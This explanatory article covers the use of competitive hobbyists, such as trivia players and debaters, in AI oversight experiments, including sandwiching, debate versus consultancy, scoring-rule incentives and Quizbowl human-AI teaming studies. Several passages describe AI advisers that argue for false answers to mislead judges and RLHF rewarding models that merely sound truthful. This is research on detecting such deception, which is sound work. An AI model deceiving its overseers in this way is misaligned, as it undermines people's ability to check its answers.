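# Competitive Hobbyists as Participants in AI Oversight Experiments

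## What oversight experiments ask of their participants

Competitive hobbyists regularly play or compete in an activity for its own sake, within a community that has rules, rankings or tournaments. Examples include trivia players, student debaters, chess players and amateur forecasters. Since at least 2019, researchers have recruited them for experiments on how humans work with and supervise AI systems. Most other participants in these experiments are people who do paid tasks on online platforms. The experiments measure what a person can do with an AI system's help or despite its deceptive answers, so the results may depend on who takes part.

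### Scalable oversight and the need for human subjects

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check, and the term also covers the methods proposed for doing so. The problem arises from the ordinary way of training a chatbot, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and developers train the model towards answers that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this training rewards a model for merely sounding truthful if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish two jobs that a better method might do. It could supply training rewards that make honesty the model's best policy, or it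 could catch false statements and bad actions once the model is in use.

A weaker AI model can play the supervisor for a fraction of the cost, but experiments use people partly because people and models behave differently in that position, as Carro, Mester and colleagues reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave another reason in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Any method that learns from human judgment depends on how good that judgment is, and some methods may amplify its strengths or its flaws, so that a careful judge reaches answers beyond their own knowledge while a biased one becomes more biased. There would then be a threshold of ability below which the method fails. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition, and they did not know whether people fall above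 or below it, which only an experiment on people could show.

The question has since become more practical because AI agents now carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work. With the existing display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

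### Sandwiching

To judge whether a non-expert supervised a system well, somebody has to know the right answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 to address this problem, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person and less capable than an expert. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of the required skill and knowledge but does not reliably use it. The experts take no part until the end, and the non-experts may not consult the experts' writing. Bowman and colleagues imagine people with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a textbook.

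The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then compare the outcome with what their own careful supervision would have produced. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to do the final check on a system more capable than every expert.

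Bowman and colleagues simplified their own trial in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and the researchers used the answer keys of two existing tests instead of the experts. One test, MMLU, has exam questions up to professional level. The other, QuALITY, has questions about short stories of some 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to search. Unaided people answered 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions correctly. The model alone scored 66% and 67% at best, and people with the model scored 75% and 77%. Published estimates for experts are 90% and 94%.

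Those figures leave out two of the ten participants. One scored 84% unaided on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories, both well above the model, whereas sandwiching requires non-experts who do worse than the model. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but from their dealings with the two they thought one was unusually talented at trivia and the other at speed-reading. A sandwiching experiment may therefore have to exclude strong trivia players. With a more capable model, it could include abler participants, but experts who outperform the model would be harder to find.

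The three roles are still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert wants software but can neither specify it fully nor check the code. The model writes a requirements document, and an expert evaluates the result.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is one of the oversight methods that sandwiching can test. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both see a question, state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second answers that an expedited service takes only two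 weeks, and they continue until one side has no answer left. The judge only has to follow the single line of argument that both sides thought decisive, rather than survey every consideration about every destination.

The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an analogy from the theory of computation. They replaced the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only problems in the class P. If one agent may offer evidence x for H to check, H can settle problems in NP, which have the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some x that H accepts. If a second agent may answer with any objection y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and each further turn adds another quantifier.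 When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. So a very limited judge can in principle supervise very powerful agents. But human judges make mistakes that H does not, so Irving and colleagues left the central claim to be tested by experiment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute still treat it as open. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) present debate as one proposed answer for when people can no longer efficiently judge what AI systems do.

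Experiments on debate need a baseline, since a judge might do well just by listening to an expert. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues let the judge question the consultant and gave the consultant twice as much space as a debater, so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the only adviser may be deceiving you and nobody else is there to object.

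Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider consultancy too weak a baseline. If debate beats it, that may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side alone half the time. They would rather measure how much a method favours an honest agent over a lying one, using the agent score difference, log p(true) − log p(false). Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes whatever an agent says scores zero, however often the agent is right. Carro and colleagues still use consultancy, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with both consultancy and a baseline in which the judge sees the answer without an argument.

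### The roles a person can fill

The judge must decide what is true with less knowledge or skill than the advisers. Carro and colleagues, for instance, had people judge arguments about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life. Judges must not already know the answer, and they must read the arguments.

A person can also play the AI. In 2019 no system could hold a serious debate in natural language, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed that people act as the debaters. The debater has to know more than the judge and, half the time, has to lie well, but specialists may have practised only telling the truth about their subject. Human liars also give themselves away. Irving and Askell built a game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue over it before a judge who cannot see it. They noticed that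 the judge could ruin the game by giving each side fifteen seconds to list details, which is easy for the honest player and hard for the liar, for reasons that might not apply to a machine. To find enough debaters, they suggested counting knowledge of hobbies and sports as expertise and making the experiments interesting enough to attract volunteers. Michael and colleagues recruited from the New York University debate team.

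The need for such stand-ins has shrunk. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 does all the debating and consulting. The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project still allows for human participants where language models are not yet capable enough to carry out a protocol. The need for human judges has not shrunk in the same way, because they are the ones being studied.

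A third option is to make the participant the AI's teammate. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) paired people with a computer to play Quizbowl, a trivia game. Each question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first, and players try to answer before it ends. The computer suggested answers and showed its reasons, and the human decided when to interrupt and whether to trust the suggestions. Unlike the judge of a debate, a teammate may already know the answer and must weigh that knowledge against the computer's suggestion.

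Finally, people supply baselines. To tell whether an oversight method helped, researchers need to know how similar people do without it, and sandwiching also needs a score from experts. Carro and colleagues get their baseline by asking judges for an answer before the debate begins. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people picked the more persuasive of two arguments, and the researchers checked an AI judge's picks against theirs. Careless participants do particular damage here, because a low human baseline makes whatever is compared with it look better.

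Public contests also recruit people to look for faults in models.

### Hobbyist communities and crowdworker pools

A competitive hobbyist community is a participant pool that exists before the researcher arrives, with its own meeting places, rules and ways of keeping score. A crowdworker pool is a group of people a researcher recruits and pays per task or per hour through an online platform such as Prolific, Mechanical Turk or Upwork.

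| | Competitive hobbyist community | Crowdworker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Thousands of students play Quizbowl each year; Feng and Boyd-Graber drew 40 players from a forum | Hundreds of people for a single study; 507 for Carro and colleagues |
| Cost | Sometimes only prizes, plus the work of building a game worth playing | $4 for a survey of about 13.5 minutes, and $1 more for passing attention checks, in *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
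| Measured skill | Ratings, rankings and match results in the activity itself | Approval rate on earlier tasks, with minimums of 95% and 99% in these two studies |
| Reason for taking part | Enjoyment, improvement, rank | Pay |
| Who is left out | Everyone who does not play | People who are not on the platform, or who fail its filters for language, residence or approval |

The row on skill needs a qualification, because a hobbyist's rating helps only if the researcher can see it. When visible, it is more informative than an approval rate, which records whether earlier clients accepted a person's work and is weak evidence of ability at a new task. Online Quizbowl is usually anonymous, and Feng and Boyd-Graber collected nothing about their players except an optional e-mail address, so they had to estimate skill from play during the experiment. The size of the participant pool may matter more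 in future than it does now. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leaves open the possibility that training an advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people, which is about the size of the whole Quizbowl community.

Unlike participants in either pool, professionals do the task, or something close to it, for a living. They are the natural choice for the experts in a sandwiching experiment, but their time is expensive. Professionals are not always more skilled than amateurs, though. Irving and Askell cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals. Student volunteers take part because they are on campus and receive course credit or a small payment, so they may have no skill at the task or interest in it.

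Some participants belong to more than one of these groups. Of the 19 people who debated and judged for Michael and colleagues, 12 were undergraduates from the debate team, which made them students, competitive hobbyists and hourly employees of the university. The gifted trivia player whom Bowman and colleagues excluded came to them through a data-labelling company that paid at least $20 an hour.

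### The argument for recruiting hobbyists

Researchers seldom write out in full why a hobbyist community should make a better pool. The following is a reconstruction from scattered remarks:

1. The people who oversee advanced AI in earnest will be skilled and motivated.
2. Ordinary crowdworkers often are neither.
3. Members of competitive communities are both.
4. The way they behave in their games carries over to oversight.

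If all four hold, an experiment on hobbyists predicts the performance of real overseers better than the same experiment on crowdworkers.

Irving and Askell come close to stating the first premise of the argument for using competitive hobbyists. They expected developers to select and train their judges, and hoped to find "superjudges" as Tetlock had found superforecasters. Feng and Boyd-Graber, the trivia researchers at Maryland, come closest to making the whole argument. They write that a proper test of whether a machine's explanations help people requires real tasks and "motivated real users", and that Quizbowl offers a large supply of them. They credit their experiment to players who love the game and want to improve, and so were willing to learn an unfamiliar interface and compete under slightly odd rules. They recruited novices from Mechanical Turk and, to encourage good faith, required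 each to give at least twenty answers and finish with a positive score.

The researchers make more modest claims about work beyond the game. They call their evaluation realistic but specific to its task, and they have in mind a wider application to simultaneous interpreting, where the interpreter also trades accuracy against delay. Their computer teammate makes mistakes but never tries to mislead the player. They do not claim that a person's behaviour at a quiz table predicts how that person would behave towards an AI system that might be lying.

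## Motivation: pay, prizes, rank and enjoyment

The argument for recruiting hobbyists assumes that they are motivated, but motivation has several parts. In an experiment where people judge debates, willingness to take part determines whether someone signs up, and persistence determines whether they judge three debates or thirty. Effort per item is the care they give each debate. Judges also have their own aims, which may differ from the experimenter's. For example, a judge may want to top a ranking, while the experimenter wants an honest probability. An incentive can strengthen one part of motivation and leave another unchanged or weaken it.

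Researchers seldom explain which motive they are trying to influence. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI system's help. Of the 88 that described the payment, 47 combined a base sum with a bonus, and most gave no reason for the amounts. Kaur and colleagues warn that money can become the main motive for participants who are supposed to act as if the decision itself mattered.

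### Pay and the quality of crowdwork

In 2009 Mason and Watts found that Mechanical Turk workers on higher fixed pay completed more tasks but did not do them any better. Some later experiments found the same result and others did not, and Ho, Suri and colleagues investigated why in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone was promised 50 cents. Some workers could earn a bonus of one dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some got the same bonus whatever they found, and the rest got no bonus. Workers in both bonus groups found about 1.3 more mistakes, on average, than those on the basic rate, so higher pay improved quality here even when it was unconditional.

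Ho and colleagues favour fear of rejection as the explanation. When a client rejects work, the worker earns nothing for it and their approval rate falls. When the researchers promised to accept the work of anyone who found a single mistake, workers on the basic rate found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Workers seem to treat ordinary pay as if it depended on quality, so higher pay gives them more to lose. In most of the earlier experiments, extra money had little room to improve the work because the task was easy or the instructions may have shown workers how much was enough. The results of *Crowd IQ*, another study of Mechanical Turk, fit this account. Workers did better when wrong answers could lower their reputation score, and performance did not always rise with pay.

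Ho and colleagues found that a bonus improved work only if it was large enough to notice and the task was one where people who spent longer did better. Oversight tasks may not meet the second condition. A judge might read a debate more carefully for an extra dollar, but that will not expose a lie that depends on something the judge cannot check. Researchers can easily test for this by seeing whether judges who take longer are right more often.

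Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fifty questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved their performance, but a very small one made it worse than no bonus at all. Some psychologists think a token payment weakens the enjoyment or pride people would otherwise bring to a task. Others dispute this, but if it is true, paying a few cents per question could harm an experiment on trivia enthusiasts more than one on crowdworkers, because crowdworkers don't take part for the trivia.

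### Volunteers and paid workers on the same task

Volunteers on the website Planet Hunters search graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of a star. For *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues gave the same job to 356 Mechanical Turk workers, using graphs with artificial dips so that they knew the right answers. They paid some workers for each dip marked, some for each graph and some for each minute, all at rates that came to about $5 an hour.

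| | Graphs per session | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were real dips | Share of real dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid volunteers | not comparable | about 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Pay per mark | 39 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Pay per graph | 61 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Pay per minute | 46 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Volunteers and workers did about equally well overall. The volunteers' accuracy fell less as the dips became harder to see, perhaps because they were more interested or because they knew more, since some were serious amateur astronomers. The comparison is rough because the volunteers had different instructions and a different interface, and their times may include time spent on extra questions.

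The differences between the paid groups are more telling, because Mao and colleagues assigned workers to them at random. Workers paid per graph completed the most graphs but spent the least time on each, so this scheme raised persistence but reduced effort. Workers paid per mark made more marks, and a larger share of them were false. Mao and colleagues suggest that people paid for each dip they mark may sincerely come to see more dips, so the false marks need not have been dishonest. Workers also behaved as if they cared about more than money. Many stopped early because they doubted that their work was good enough, some because they feared rejection and some because they did not want to submit bad data.

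Other platforms offer participants information instead of money. LabintheWild, for example, runs short online experiments and shows participants how they compare with other people. In *LabintheWild*, Reinecke and Gajos repeated a laboratory study in which people rated the look of websites twice, after seeing each for half a second. Of 199 North American participants aged 18 to 24, 86% gave ratings that correlated above 0.8 between the two rounds, compared with 75% of the 20 people in the original laboratory study. Reinecke and Gajos also cite a similar site, TestMyBrain, whose founders compared volunteers with laboratory participants in four experiments and found no significant differences. So unpaid online volunteers can match supervised laboratory participants, at least on tasks of five to fifteen minutes.

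Neither comparison included paid online workers. *Personalized Feedback Versus Money* (Ye, Reinecke and Robert, 2017) did, using the same website task. On a nine-point scale, LabintheWild volunteers changed their ratings by an average of 0.85 points between the two rounds, and ordinary Mechanical Turk workers changed theirs by 0.95. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it disappeared when the researchers recruited only experienced workers with approval rates above 98%, who changed their ratings by 0.86. Offering ordinary workers the same personal feedback that volunteers received, on top of their 80 cents, did not make them more consistent.

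Volunteers also differ in why they take part. Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke (2017), in *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments*, asked 7,674 people on LabintheWild how far they were taking part out of boredom, for fun, to help science, to learn about themselves or to compare themselves with others. Each extra point of boredom on a five-point scale raised the odds of failing an attention check by 44%, while people who wanted to help science were less likely to drop out. Comparing oneself with others is the closest of the five to a competitor's motive, and its effects were mixed. People who felt it strongly were slightly more accurate on a colour-vision test with right answers. They were slightly less consistent when rating websites, which had no right answers, and more likely to give the same response to every item of a closing questionnaire. Jun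 and colleagues guess that they were trying to do well at the ratings by some standard of their own instead of reporting what they felt. All the effects on results were weak, but they suggest that competitive people try harder where there is something to win.

### The scoring rule in the NYU debate experiment

Michael and colleagues wanted their judges at New York University to be both careful and honest. They paid everyone by the hour, whatever the score, and used a leaderboard to supply the motive. There were three leaderboards, for judging, for arguing the correct answer and for arguing the wrong one, and the researchers asked participants to make their average score in each role as high as they could. A judge's score for one debate was

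S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the true answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue for another round. Leaving the deduction aside, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, a judge who says 50% scores −1, and a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their side. They had no deduction for length, because a debater who expected to lose might then have argued badly to get it over with.

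The formula is a proper scoring rule, which means that people expect the best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of answer A. Reporting 75% gives an expected score of 0.75 × log₂(0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25), or −0.81. Reporting 95% gives −1.14, because the penalty for being wrong is much larger. In general, a judge who believes the probabilities q but reports p expects to score lower than with an honest report by the sum of q × log₂(q/p) over the possible answers. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The deduction for length doesn't affect the proof because it is the same whatever the judge reports.

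The deduction affects when the judge should stop. If a judge who is 75% confident expects the next round to change that to either 90% or 60%, with equal chance, the expected score afterwards is the average of −0.47 and −0.97, which is −0.72. The gain of about 0.09 is larger than the deduction of 0.05, so the judge should continue. If the next round would change the judge's confidence only to 80% or 70%, the gain is about 0.01, and the judge should stop unless later rounds are expected to add more.

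Michael and colleagues set the penalty for each round at 0.05, expecting judges to continue until they were very sure. They reasoned that a judge at 90% confidence would gain from another round even if it raised confidence by only two percentage points. Judges still often stopped too early, and the researchers suspect this was because their calculation left out the time and effort of another round. The calculation may also be partly at fault because it doesn't allow for confidence falling as well as rising. A judge who expects to be at 92% after the next round should already be at 92%. If a judge at 90% is equally likely to move to 92% or 88%, the round raises the expected score by only about 0.003. To offset the penalty for a single round, the judge must expect to move about seven and a half percentage points in one direction or the other. A judge who badly wanted to lead the table therefore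 sometimes had good reason to stop at a point the researchers later counted as too early.

The scores also cast doubt on how well the rule worked as an incentive. In three of the four settings, including both with AI debaters or consultants, the average was below −1, so judges would have done better to report 50% confidence at the start and stop. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the deduction for length, but the deduction cannot fully explain it. Human consultancies lasted four rounds on average, and judges scored an average of −1.24 even though they picked the right answer about three times in four. Adding back the entire deduction, at most 0.2, would raise that score only to −1.04. Overconfident errors must account for the rest. In every setting, judges who reported 90% confidence or more were right less often than they said.

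### Ranking and honest probabilities

The leaderboard itself may be one reason for such overconfidence. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but a forecaster who wants to finish first has a different aim. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both aims and shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate, moving the reported probability towards zero or one.

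*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration. Anna thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, Ben thinks 90%, and whoever scores better wins the prize. If both report honestly, Anna wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. The exaggeration lowers her expected score only from 0.84 to about 0.82 under the quadratic scoring rule, 1 − (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

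Some competitors submit forecasts that differ from their real estimates to improve their chance of placing highly. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest that the data-science site Kaggle runs on the US college basketball tournament. Landgraf told Kaggle that the winning method modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this hurts a contest's organisers in two ways, because the forecasts are not the entrants' real estimates and the entrants spend effort studying one another.

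No fixed formula for picking the winner solves the problem. Witkowski and colleagues proved that every contest without an element of chance leaves some forecaster with no strict reason to be honest. Paying each person according to their own score would work, but it needs many payments and has less appeal than a single large prize. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, kept an element of competition by paying each forecaster the difference between their own payment under a scoring rule and the average of everybody else's. Witkowski and colleagues turned this idea into a lottery for a single prize. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

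1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where scores lie between 0 and 1. If Anna reports her honest 80% against Ben's 90%, she expects to win 50.5% of the time, and if she reports 95% she expects 49.4%. Honesty is now the better choice, though only just.

The lottery is fair to honest forecasters, but it gives even the best of them only a small chance of winning. With n participants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so at NYU, which had 19, a perfect judge would win at most about one time in ten. People who compete for pleasure may not enjoy a contest that the best player usually loses. A second version runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, and honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as forecasters treat the events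 as independent.

Neither lottery would fit the NYU experiment without changes. Both require everyone to forecast the same events, but the NYU judges judged different debates. Both also need a scoring rule with a lowest possible score, which the logarithmic rule lacks because a judge who gives the true answer a probability of zero scores minus infinity. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honesty strictly the best strategy can also favour forecasters in order of their logarithmic scores. An experimenter who wanted an honest contest would have to switch to a rule such as the quadratic rule. Alternatively, the experimenter could keep the contest and correct the forecasts afterwards. Lichtendahl and Winkler show how to do this, but the correction requires knowing how much each person cares about winning.

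The NYU leaderboard may have distorted the judges' reports, but how much is unknown. Judges had less temptation to report strategically because there was no prize for first place, the ranking used an average over many debates, and the researchers asked for a high average rather than a high rank. People are also often overconfident when they aren't competing, so the judges' overconfidence is not evidence of strategy. An experiment could separate strategic reporting from ordinary overconfidence by running the same debates with some judges on a public leaderboard and others seeing only their own scores.

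### The wish to win and calibrated trust

Many oversight experiments measure calibrated trust, which means relying on an AI adviser as much as its reliability warrants. Over-reliance is dropping a correct answer for the AI's wrong advice, and under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer when the AI's advice is correct. Wanting to win should help when the experiment scores decisions as right or wrong, because a player who loses points by following bad advice has a reason to learn when the advice is bad. The colour-vision result is weak evidence that competitive people try harder at tasks of this kind.

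A ranking is more likely to do harm when researchers treat stated probabilities as judges' actual beliefs. A judge who reports 95% while believing 80% looks more trusting than they are. Exaggerating towards zero or one does not change which answer the judge favours, so a ranking is a much greater threat to the NYU findings on confidence than to the comparison of debate with consultancy, which counted correct verdicts.

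The rules of a game can also make reliance on AI harder to measure. In Quizbowl, which Feng and Boyd-Graber used, a player who waits to be certain may lose the question to a faster rival. Interrupting to give an AI suggestion that the player only half believes can therefore be good play, but a researcher might record it as over-reliance. Pride could reduce reliance if a strong player would rather answer unaided than owe a point to the AI. These effects also complicate comparisons between participant pools. The same leaderboard is probably a stronger incentive for hobbyists, who play partly for rank, than for crowdworkers, who have little reason to care about beating strangers.

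## Expertise: trivia players and paid workers with an AI teammate

Trivia players may try harder than crowdworkers, but they also know more. Expertise at a quiz means knowing the answers and judging how likely your own answer is to be right. Judging your own accuracy may matter more for oversight, because the judge in a debate isn't supposed to know the answer. The trivia game Quizbowl is a good place to study both skills, because researchers have given trivia players and Mechanical Turk workers the same computer teammate and compared how they used it.

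### Quizbowl as a test of trust

In Quizbowl, a moderator reads out a question several sentences long, and the first player to press a buzzer stops the reading and must answer. A right answer earns ten points. A wrong answer before the end of the question loses five, and the player's team can't try again. The clues get easier as the question goes on. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that opens with the aria "Un Bel Di", moves on to a consul named Sharpless and a maid named Suzuki, and ends by asking for the Puccini opera about Cio-Cio San. An opera lover can answer *Madama Butterfly* during the first sentence, while most people need the last one.

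On the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the buzzers work only after the host has finished reading, so players who know the answer compete on reaction time. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, argue that Quizbowl measures knowledge better because players can interrupt at any word. After each word, a player must decide whether the clues so far are enough to answer. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, therefore treat the game as both question answering and a sequence of decisions. If a computer displays its own guess during the reading, when a player interrupts also shows something about how much they trust the computer.

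### The 2019 comparison

Feng and Boyd-Graber's 2019 computer teammate was a type of search program that language models have since replaced. It looked for the Wikipedia page or old Quizbowl question whose words best matched the clues so far and gave the subject of that text as its answer. It updated its guess every four words.

The program could list its ten best guesses with a score for each, show passages from the matching texts as evidence, or highlight the words in the question that had produced the match. Each of these three explanations could be on or off, which made eight combinations, including one with no help. The researchers varied the combination at random from question to question, so they could compare how each player did with and without a given explanation.

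The researchers recruited 40 trivia players from an online forum and 40 workers from Mechanical Turk, and collected 160 questions that the Quizbowl community had not seen before. After they dropped people who had answered very few questions, 30 trivia players with 1,983 answers and 30 crowdworkers with 600 answers remained. Most crowdworkers stopped at the required 20 questions. Seven trivia players answered all 160, which accounted for 1,120 answers, more than half of their group's total.

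Feng and Boyd-Graber then fitted a separate regression for each group to predict whether an answer would be right. The predictors were the identities of the player and the question, the combination of explanations, and how much of the question the player had heard. The regression for the trivia players also included the number of opponents and the best opponent's accuracy.

As expected, the trivia players were more accurate than the crowdworkers when neither had help, and the explanations changed their accuracy less. Highlighting helped the players most, and combining it with evidence helped more than the two separate effects would suggest. Crowdworkers gained most from the evidence. Combining it with highlighting gave them no extra benefit, and combining it with the list of guesses worked less well than the separate effects would suggest. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the crowdworkers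 had too much to read at once, whereas experienced players know when they can safely look away from the question.

The two groups also differed in when they answered. Without explanations, crowdworkers waited much longer than trivia players before interrupting the question. With explanations, they interrupted about as early as the trivia players but were right less often. Explanations did not lead the trivia players to interrupt significantly earlier, although more of their correct answers came early. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that crowdworkers trusted the computer too much and that trivia players were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

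Trivia players sometimes ignored good suggestions too. For one question, the computer correctly suggested Copernicus, and its evidence mentioned the right book and preface. But the passage said that the preface was "not actually by him", and three trivia players rejected the suggestion and gave wrong answers. On a question about Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*, by contrast, three players who saw the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point, while nobody without the evidence answered correctly until 72% of the way through.

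### What else differed between the groups

Expertise was only one of several differences between the trivia players and the crowdworkers.

| | Trivia players | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Other trivia players, in real time | None |
| Reward | The game itself, and prizes for finishing all 160 questions | Payment for the task |
| Requirements | None | At least 20 answers and a final score above zero |
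| Average number of answers | 66 | 20 |
| Interface | Modelled on a website where many of them practised | Probably unfamiliar |
| Recruitment | Replied to a post on a trivia forum | Accepted a paid task |

The finding about trust is hard to interpret because the crowdworkers had no opponents. Trivia players had rivals to beat, but crowdworkers could wait until the end of a question at no risk, so interrupting early did nothing for their score. It did let them get through twenty questions sooner, and the suggestion on the screen gave them an answer to use. Either too much trust or hurry would produce early answers that were often wrong.

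A worker could have rushed and still reached the required score. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost five, so someone who interrupted every question needed only seven right answers out of twenty to finish above zero.

Practice is another possible explanation. The average trivia player saw the computer succeed and fail on more than three times as many questions as the crowdworkers did, so they had more chance to learn when it was reliable. Comparing the crowdworkers with each trivia player's first twenty answers would reduce this difference, but not the other differences between the groups.

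The findings within each group are stronger, because each player saw randomly chosen explanations on each question. They suggest that which explanation looks most useful depends on which group a researcher tests. But the crowdworkers gave only about 75 answers for each of the eight combinations, so the ranking of explanations for that group is less certain. The experiment cannot show that knowing more trivia caused the difference between the groups.

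It also did not measure over-reliance directly, because players did not record their own answers before seeing the computer's help. A player who entered a wrong suggestion may have given up a correct answer or may have had none.

### The 2022 comparison

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, ran a second experiment with both groups. The computer's best guess was always visible, and a learning program chose which explanations to add for each player and question, adjusting its choices according to how well the player did. The researchers compared this with showing every explanation, a random selection, or only a signal that told the player when to buzz. They weighted correct answers by how likely each was to beat a human opponent, so earlier answers earned more credit. A correct answer halfway through a question counted as 0.3, and one at the end as 0.05.

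Explanations chosen for the individual worked best in both groups. With them, trivia players did better than the computer playing alone, and crowdworkers did about as well as the computer. Crowdworkers who saw the computer's guess without any explanation did much worse than the computer, though they would have matched it if they had copied its answers when it would have buzzed. Players in both groups who saw the buzzing signal also scored below the computer, so they cannot have followed the signal consistently. Too much trust therefore does not fully explain the crowdworkers' poor results in this experiment. When the AI is much better than the person, copying it scores well, but a person who always copies provides no oversight.

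The second comparison had the same weakness as the first. Twenty trivia players answered 144 questions in a live tournament, with promotion and relegation between three rooms, while twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions alone. Feng and Boyd-Graber wanted to train the program on both groups together but thought the game too hard for unaided crowdworkers, especially against opponents. Each group also had only twenty people to divide among four or five conditions.

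Concern for the trivia players' enjoyment also limited the design. The forum post had promised them a game with explanations from an AI, so the researchers included a condition without explanations only for the crowdworkers. As a result, the experiment cannot show how much explanations helped the trivia players compared with having none.

### Choosing and muting AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments, one in person and one online, in which 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. The players had competed for about three years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows. They played for enjoyment and for $600 in prizes across the two events.

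Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available. The agents' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%. The agents had nicknames such as Magicarp, so players had to learn from experience which ones were good. Before each round of the in-person tournament, teams took turns picking two agents each, starting with the lowest-scoring team. The online tournament had a similar draft before each game. Teams tended to prefer agents that scored well on the opening questions, with a rank correlation of 0.81 in person and 0.60 online. Each tournament had only eight agents, and the online correlation was not statistically significant.

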